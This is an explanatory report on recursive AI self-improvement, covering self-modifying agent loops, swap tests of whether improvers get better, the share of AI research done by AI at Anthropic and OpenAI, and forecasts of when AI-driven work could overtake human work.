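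Scores can also rise by luck. Chen and colleagues calculate that if no proposal were better than the starting system and scores differed only by chance, a loop that kept every new record would still accept 4.2 of 99 proposals on average. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run, and four and two in two other runs, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. The scores on outside benchmarks are much better evidence. At least one of the final agent's new features, a rule meant to avoid picking lucky results, never changed which result the agent picked.

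### Where the gains levelled off

AIDE² kept rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements became rarer after the first few steps but did not stop. Most of the gain on the outside benchmarks had come by step 47, and after that only ALE-Bench improved clearly. In the Anthropic project, the scale left almost no room for improvement above 0.97, because a score of 1 means the strong model does as well as it would with correct labels.

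It is unknown whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving after 80 rounds. Its gains also depended on which language model the agent used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5 percent on that benchmark, against 19 percent for the original agent. With the same model, the best agent from the Polyglot run gained only 1.2 points on Polyglot. Similarly, AIDE²'s final agent was not clearly better than its first on MLE-Bench when both used Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison.

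Some loops reach their limit within a few rounds. Chen and colleagues describe one for heart recordings. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Scores on three of the benchmarks fell in the last round, although the error rate on the loop's own feedback data fell from about 40 to 21 percent over the three rounds.

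*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent will run out of ways to improve itself if the set of changes it can make is fixed. Its progress can keep accelerating only while new kinds of change become available. An agent that can rewrite its harness but not its model will eventually fix most of what the harness does badly. People can then give it a better model or permission to change more of itself, which may make new improvements possible. Yudkowsky described the same dependence on people's upgrades at his third stage of recursion.

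### Did the improved systems become better at improving?

The question hardly applies to AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's agents, because AlphaEvolve improves programs other than itself and Claude Opus 4.6 did not change during the Anthropic project. Their results could help build a better improver later, but only if somebody uses them for that.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that self-modification helps. Zhang and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench experiment with the original agent making all the changes, even after it had produced better agents. The best score was 39 percent instead of 50. An unchanging improver could account for 19 of the 30 points gained in the full version, and letting the improver change added the other 11. On a smaller set of Polyglot tasks, the score was 28 percent with the unchanging improver and 38 percent with the changing one. Without the archive,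 a fixed part of the system that people had designed, the SWE-bench score reached only 23 percent, so the archive mattered even more than self-modification.

This comparison does not isolate the later improvers' skill, because the two versions soon had different agents to work on. Suppose any improver would gain 0.1 points from one agent and 0.8 from another. An early improver that worked on the first would look much worse than a later one that worked on the second, even if they were equally good. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver identical copies of a system and equal budgets.

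Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they called an ignition test. They took the agent from step 47 and had either that agent itself or the engineers' agent improve it for 50 steps, with three runs for each. The final grade averaged 0.780 when the step-47 agent improved itself and 0.782 when the engineers' agent improved it. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each were too few to show that this was more than chance. The researchers called the result inconclusive and said that doing enough runs to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

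Even a clear result would not have shown whether the step-47 agent is a better improver than the weaker agent AIDE² started from, because the test compared it only with the human-built agent. It may well be better than the starting agent. If it is also about as good as the human-built one, AI has roughly caught up with two years of human work on this task, but there would be no sign yet of an improver that outdoes the one that made it.

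Other systems have produced more favourable results. In a swap test of one called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of the system, and the updated improver added 7.2 to an identical copy. In an older system, STOP, the self-improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a third system, Hyperagents, whose evolved agents produced an improvement of 0.630 on the unfamiliar task of grading olympiad mathematics, while the initial agent produced none. Chen and colleagues do not count this as a swap test, because the experiment transferred the agent that did the grading along with the agent that improved it.

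The review found 26 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving and claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported a relevant comparison, and 22 of the comparisons favoured the new method. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four, and the exception was STOP. These few results show that an AI system can become better at improving in a limited setting, but not how often this happens, especially as only 22 percent of the 90 self-described recursive systems had independent test results from two or more complete runs.

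One successful swap test would not establish acceleration. Each new improver would have to beat the last, and the advantage would have to grow over many generations without a matching rise in cost. A September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at producing the next ones, but that no study had yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement. That finding reflects both the results so far and a shortage of suitable tests, so it does not rule out acceleration.

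## Who does most of the work at the leading AI companies now?

By volume, AI already does most of the work of building new models at Anthropic and OpenAI. It writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's research agents run for about three times as many hours as its researchers work. But people at both companies still choose the goals and decide which results to trust. Development there is probably still programmer-dominated, although less so than a year ago.

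### Code and output at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its codebase in May. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80 percent figure may be too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the rest comes from other automatic tools.

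The amount of code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The figures have risen since then. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code, a figure from the stock-market filing Anthropic made as it prepares to sell shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated item on a Chinese financial news site, cites the amended filing as saying that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code in September and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, code per engineer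 rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. No other evidence suggests that research sped up by nearly as much, so code volume has become a poor measure of progress.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model that spring, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which excluded extra work that AI had made worthwhile. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR's trials showed that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

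Measuring the extra work by the time a person would have needed can overstate its value. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not have happened without Claude, so they were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

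Claude has also become more reliable. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge coding sessions, and counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the employee wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. However, Claude was given the goal and only had to find a way to reach it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people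 at choosing goals.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Code is only one part of AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index, which uses Epoch AI's levels of automation to measure how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI.

Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people only supervise. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

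To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

The index is compatible with AI doing more or less than half of the work, depending on how much credit Claude deserves for collaborating. If Claude deserves 90 percent of the credit for the tasks it leads and half the credit for the 64 percent of tasks on which it collaborates, it has done 55 percent of the work. If it deserves only a quarter of the credit for collaborating, its share falls to 39 percent. Both calculations assume that all tasks are equally valuable, but a decision about how to train the next model may matter more than hundreds of repairs to the software that trains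 it.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can make some of these decisions. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

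Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better. To check whether the judge simply preferred AI suggestions, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The models won only about 20 percent of the time in that test.

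One can combine the two results to estimate how Claude would do overall. Suppose every moment resembles one group or the other, and the researcher goes astray at a fraction q of them. If Mythos Preview wins 64 percent of the time when the researcher goes astray and 20 percent otherwise, then

Overall win rate = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.44q

This is above one half only if q is greater than 0.68, meaning the researcher goes astray at more than two thirds of all decisions. If the researcher goes astray at a quarter of them, the model wins 31 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because many real decisions fall between the two groups, but it suggests that Mythos Preview was still clearly worse than Anthropic's researchers at choosing the next step.

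A model that wins 31 percent of the time can still be very useful, because a researcher who recognised all of its better suggestions could improve almost a third of their decisions. Progress would speed up, but the researcher would still be choosing which suggestions to follow. The test also covers only steps within a project, not the decision to start it.

### OpenAI's agents in hours, dollars and tokens

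OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the agents together ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked, or 76 percent of the combined hours. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this doesn't mean one AI did more than three days of human research in a day. Running time, like token counts, also rises when an agent works badly.

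Spending is more informative. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI per day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If employing a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 per working day, AI would account for 13 percent of the combined cost for the median researcher and 64 percent at the 90th percentile. The true shares are probably lower because running the models should cost OpenAI less than it charges for them. They would also vary with pay, since OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

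OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of work. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were doing more of every kind of work, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably. High-level planning still accounted for a very small share of the tokens. Token counts can understate AI's part in planning, but OpenAI says people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems.

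The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These success rates can't be compared with Anthropic's, because Anthropic doesn't count a session as a success if the employee had to correct Claude.

Technical support is one area where AI has clearly replaced people. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power than in 2025, so AI may not be the only cause.

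OpenAI believes it has met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Development could remain strongly programmer-dominated even if such a system did a great deal of work, because people would still define its tasks.

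### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI also tests its models on improving AI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Recursive Self-Improvement index combines tasks modelled on real AI research. The models have to debug research systems, optimize training recipes and kernels (the small programs that run on graphics processors), run machine-learning experiments, and improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5. The Decoder also reports that Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt.

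The tests are internal, so outsiders cannot examine the tasks or check how well they represent OpenAI's research. The 16.2-point difference also doesn't show how either model compares with a human researcher, or which abilities improved. For example, Sol could have gained most of the points by writing faster kernels and still be no better at deciding which experiment to run. The index suggests that OpenAI's newer models are better at improving AI than its older ones, but it doesn't show whether people or the older models made the newer ones better.

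OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. None reached the High threshold in AI self-improvement.

### How much the extra work speeds up progress

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 percent the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). This figure covers new code across Google, not the share of work on its AI models that AI does.

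Even within AI research, more code brings much less than a proportional increase in progress. People at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a new bottleneck. A Claude model now also checks every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that led to past incidents on claude.ai. Employees working with AI also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

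Other companies have similar problems. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

METR's independent assessment of Anthropic lets us estimate roughly how much progress the company would lose without AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared the current pace of progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain.

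If the pace of progress rose from 1 unit a year to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, progress would fall to 1.2 units a year, a removal loss of 40 percent. METR would not be surprised if the new pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which would make the loss 18 or 53 percent. All these figures are somewhat too low, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. If AI instead increased output fourfold, as in the staff poll, removing it would cut output by 75 percent.

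AI's Shapley share also depends on how much it could achieve alone. If it could achieve nothing alone, its share would be 20 percent at the doubled pace. To get more than half of the credit, Claude would have to improve Anthropic's models by more than 1.2 units a year without any staff, which is faster than the whole company improved them until October 2025.

### Execution and direction, phase by phase

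The table places each phase of AI development on Yudkowsky's scale, using evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI. The placements are judgements, and some could easily be off by a stage.

| Phase | Evidence | Probable stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | People set the priorities, and planning uses few of OpenAI's agent tokens | Occasional secondary help, or strongly programmer-dominated |
| Design | Claude often improves on a researcher's poor next step, but seldom on a good one | Strongly programmer-dominated, approaching weakly |
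| Build | Claude writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, and many employees consider it as good as human code | Rough equality, with AI in the lead where people have fixed the goal and the test |
| Run | Agents repair faults that used to require specialists, but longer tasks often need human help | Weakly programmer-dominated, or rough equality |
| Analyze | AI catches some errors that people miss, but people decide which results to trust | Strongly or weakly programmer-dominated |
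| Communicate | OpenAI's agents do more of this than in January | Unclear |

AI is strongest in execution, mainly building and running. People still lead in direction, which covers deciding, designing and much of the analysis. One Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. The developers of ZGCM-1 found the same pattern.

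The same division of work appears outside AI research. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The users made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

Whether AI or people contribute more at a company overall depends largely on how much progress comes from good direction and how much from fast execution. Giving the six phases equal weight would be misleading, because some matter more to the result than others.

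### If progress is mostly routine work

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it never got good at choosing research directions. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale up a model or experiment, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already very good at this work. If almost any sensible researcher would choose similar directions, the quality of those choices explains little of the improvement, and most of the credit should go to whoever does the rest of the work.

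METR's estimate can also support this higher reading. Removing AI would reduce Anthropic's progress by about 40 percent. If research has diminishing returns, so that progress grows with the square root of the amount of research, AI would have to supply 64 percent of the research to account for that reduction. AI might therefore already do most of the effective work at Anthropic, even though the company would keep more than half of its progress without it.

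The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so evidence from the spring may already understate its contribution. Anthropic's summer models may also have been closer to automating research than the company concluded at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

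### If direction matters more

The lower reading is based on the fact that a bad decision can waste all the work that follows it. Suppose a company has 20 possible projects, of which two would improve its next model, and its agents can finish five projects a month. A researcher who picks both good projects gets two improvements in the first month. Agents that pick at random would average one every two months, however well they wrote the code. Routine work takes up nearly all the hours in both cases, but the researcher's choice of projects makes progress in the first month four times as fast as the random picks would on average.

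The companies' assessments of their models fit this reading. Anthropic judged in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". This is compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work if the tasks it leads are mostly the easier ones.

OpenAI's intervention rate also suggests that its agents are unlikely to complete a long research project alone. If an agent has an even chance of finishing each 4–8 hour task without help, it would finish 20 in a row about once in a million attempts. In reality the chances are not independent, and some interventions only save time, as some of Lenat's did with EURISKO. But a research project lasting several months contains far more than 20 such tasks, and an early mistake can make the later ones useless.

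The lower reading is more convincing about the crossover. To reach it, AI would have to make more progress without the staff than the staff would make without AI, which requires choosing goals and recognising false results for months at a time. Neither company's evidence comes close to showing that AI can do this. But the higher reading shows that AI's contribution is now too large to treat as just assistance. Both companies are probably near the boundary between strong and weak programmer domination. AI and people already make the same kind of improvements in building and running, but most of the important ideas still seem to come from people.

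### Companies that measure themselves

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves. At Anthropic, Claude also judges whether its coding sessions succeed, compares its suggestions with researchers' choices, and assigns the levels in the automation index. The low score on the 127 strong moments is somewhat reassuring about the comparison, because a judge that simply favoured AI would have given a much higher one. The other two measures need a similar check, such as having people grade a sample of the same sessions and tasks.

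Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's contribution. High figures could impress investors before it sells shares, and they support its chief executive's call to slow down AI development. But admitting that AI had crossed a risk threshold could hurt the company. METR (2026) warns that companies are more likely to report AI's successes in research than its failures, and that it is hard to assess how much AI contributes relative to people.

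Even accurate figures can give a misleading impression. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

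METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most independent evidence about any of these companies. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although it had free use of Anthropic's models. But METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't fully check how it reached them. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations.

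Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics such as the automation index. The evaluators could also measure the share of a new model's improvement that comes from changes AI both proposed and selected, which would help decide between the higher and lower readings.

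## When could AI-driven work overtake human work?

AI could overtake the staff of a leading company in 2027 or 2028 if the more aggressive forecasts are right. Other researchers expect obstacles that would delay this for years or prevent it. The earliest dates depend heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which outsiders can only partly check.

In 2002, Yudkowsky said that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement begins, and nobody has found that point since. The forecasts from 2026 mostly address the easier question of when AI will be able to do particular kinds of work.

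### Matching the forecasts to the stages

Few forecasters date the crossover itself, but some forecast events that come close to it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts one such event in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The event is the arrival of an automated coder, defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition applies the crossover condition only to software engineering, where losing the AI would hurt the company more than losing the engineers. AI would then lead in building, but people could still supply most of the ideas.

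The group's next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, covers research as a whole. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This is nearly the same as the condition A > P, that AI alone would make more progress than the company's staff alone. The milestone is somewhat stricter because it compares AI with the world's best researchers rather than the company's own, so A should exceed P a little earlier.

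OpenAI's target for March 2028 is harder to classify. Fortune (2026) describes the planned automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI wants it to work under human supervision. It would do the same kinds of work as the staff, which rules out strong programmer domination. It would pass the crossover only if it also chose its questions well enough to make more progress alone than the staff could.

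In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark forecasts full automation, in which a frontier model can train its own successor without people. Even then, AI-driven work might not have overtaken human work. If the AI needed two years to build a successor on its own and the staff needed one, the company could do without its staff, but the staff would still contribute more.

### Targets and forecasts for 2027 and 2028

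OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target, but gives no probability of meeting it. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may set one to motivate staff or attract investors. In OpenAI's favour, it says it reached its previous target, the research intern, on time.

Clark puts the chance of full automation at about 60 percent by the end of 2028 and 30 percent by the end of 2027. He bases this mainly on benchmarks. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's results from its code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, the best score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 percent in 16 months.

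These benchmarks have clear measures of success, so they support Clark's view of engineering better than his view of research as a whole. He recognises this difference, and his probability for 2027 is lower because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI has not yet shown in a major way. If full automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

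The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, gave even odds of one before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, and they projected this forward in several ways.

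| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
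| Apply a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which software progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027, or later if the runs must also match slower progress in May 2026 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so one error could shift several dates together. The group's most aggressive forecast in August had also put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4 percent. A result so unlikely under the model is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement.

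The full model's date of February 2027 also depends on a generous estimate of AI's judgement. In its typical run, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to accept without better evidence, because in Anthropic's test of choosing the next step, an earlier model seldom improved on a researcher's good decisions.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar conclusion about timing and, like Linch, argues that doubling overall progress takes a much larger increase in research work. She estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before and researchers working roughly four to nine times as fast, or about ten times now that the easiest discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

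But even a tenfold uplift does not establish that AI-driven work has overtaken human work, because it does not show what AI could do alone. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and, though uncertain, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) nevertheless expects full automation much sooner than he did before, because AI is already better at research, and is improving faster, than he had realised.

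Forecasts have recently moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. By November, the group judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Any single date used for planning will probably change again within months.

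### Researchers who disagree about the path

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up people's work, then handle parts of research projects while people still set the overall direction, and finally carry out whole research cycles alone. On Yudkowsky's scale, people would dominate the first step strongly and the second perhaps weakly, and AI would probably dominate the last.

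Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought that steady improvements would be enough for AI to achieve recursive self-improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the possibility.

Frontier company employees and academics both have reasons for bias. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company, and these companies need to impress investors. But their employees also see new models before anyone else. Academics told Field and colleagues that their culture rewards criticism, and one said that people who raise these scenarios risk looking like crackpots. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the sample was not random, so the interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view.

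The CSET workshop of July 2025 found a similar split, which CSET traced to different views of how automation works. In one view, AI takes over a growing share of research, and each gain makes the next task easier to automate, until people hardly take part. The crossover would then come quickly. In a less dramatic version, automation grows the same way, but AI's abilities level off early because research effort brings too little improvement.

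Other participants expected some tasks to remain unautomated indefinitely. AI might write all the code and run all the experiments but never devise a new research programme. If such programmes are essential, AI-driven work would never overtake human work. Alternatively, people might keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research could then become very fast while people remained central to it.

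These views differ mainly in what they assume about the tasks AI has yet to learn. If those tasks resemble the ones it has already learned, past progress is a good guide to when AI-driven work will overtake human work. If AI has so far learned the tasks that are easiest to describe and score, progress could slow sharply when it reaches the others.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The most common way to forecast automation is to extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes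 the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can keep working.

Clark gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days, or about 6.5 months, over the whole record. Recent growth has been faster, and in April Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months.

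In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

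To turn the trend into a date, one has to choose a task length that would count as automation. If *h* is the present horizon, *L* the required one and *d* the doubling time in months, then

Months until the target = d × log₂(L / h)

If an automated coder needs a 50 percent horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 7.4 times from 12 hours. At 4 months per doubling, that would take 29.5 months from the start of February 2026, or until July 2028. The table shows how this date changes with the required horizon and the doubling time.

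| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Three working years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| 5.5 months | October 2027 | June 2029 | March 2030 |
| 6.5 months | February 2028 | January 2030 | December 2030 |

The dates in the table span more than three and a half years, although every doubling time has support in the data or in a recent forecast. In early 2026, Kokotajlo shortened both his doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4, and his required length, from three years to one. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The same changes move the date in the table from March 2030 to July 2028.

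Kokotajlo requires an 80 percent chance of success, which is harder to meet. If a model's 80 percent horizon were a tenth of its 50 percent horizon, reaching the target would take 3.3 more doublings, or 13 more months.

The starting point is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Starting from 5.3 hours instead of 12 would move the date from July 2028 to December 2028, and starting from 66 hours would move it to September 2027. The growth rate is less uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change would move the date by about three months.

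However, the same proportional increase in task length may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that includes this easy stretch could overstate how fast horizons will grow later.

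Growth could also speed up. If the first doubling took 4 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the last, AI would reach the one-year target in November 2027 and the three-year target three months later. After 40 months, the formula would give an infinite horizon. The required length then hardly matters, and the date depends almost entirely on whether the doublings get shorter.

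In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider these weaknesses serious enough that they now prefer to extrapolate uplift, or how much AI speeds up coding. They extend the growth of uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help. For example, if AI makes engineers three times as fast and the excess of 2 doubles every six months, they will be nine times as fast after a year. This method avoids choosing a task length, but forecasters still have to decide how much uplift an automated coder would provide, and most uplift figures come from unreliable self-reports.

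Neither method gives a date for the crossover. METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks. A company whose AI could complete a year of well-defined programming might still need people to decide what to program.

### Will research taste delay the crossover?

The main reason to expect a later date is research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and knowing which results to trust. Fifteen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed separated having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The argument for a delay depends on four premises.

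Clark disputes that progress needs a lot of taste, arguing, like Anthropic, that most of it is routine work. But to reach the crossover, AI must get further than the staff without their guidance, and even routine research involves deciding which repair to try and when to stop. Clark's argument therefore implies that AI needs less taste, but it still needs some.

Another premise is that AI's taste is far behind its technical skill, and current evidence supports this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

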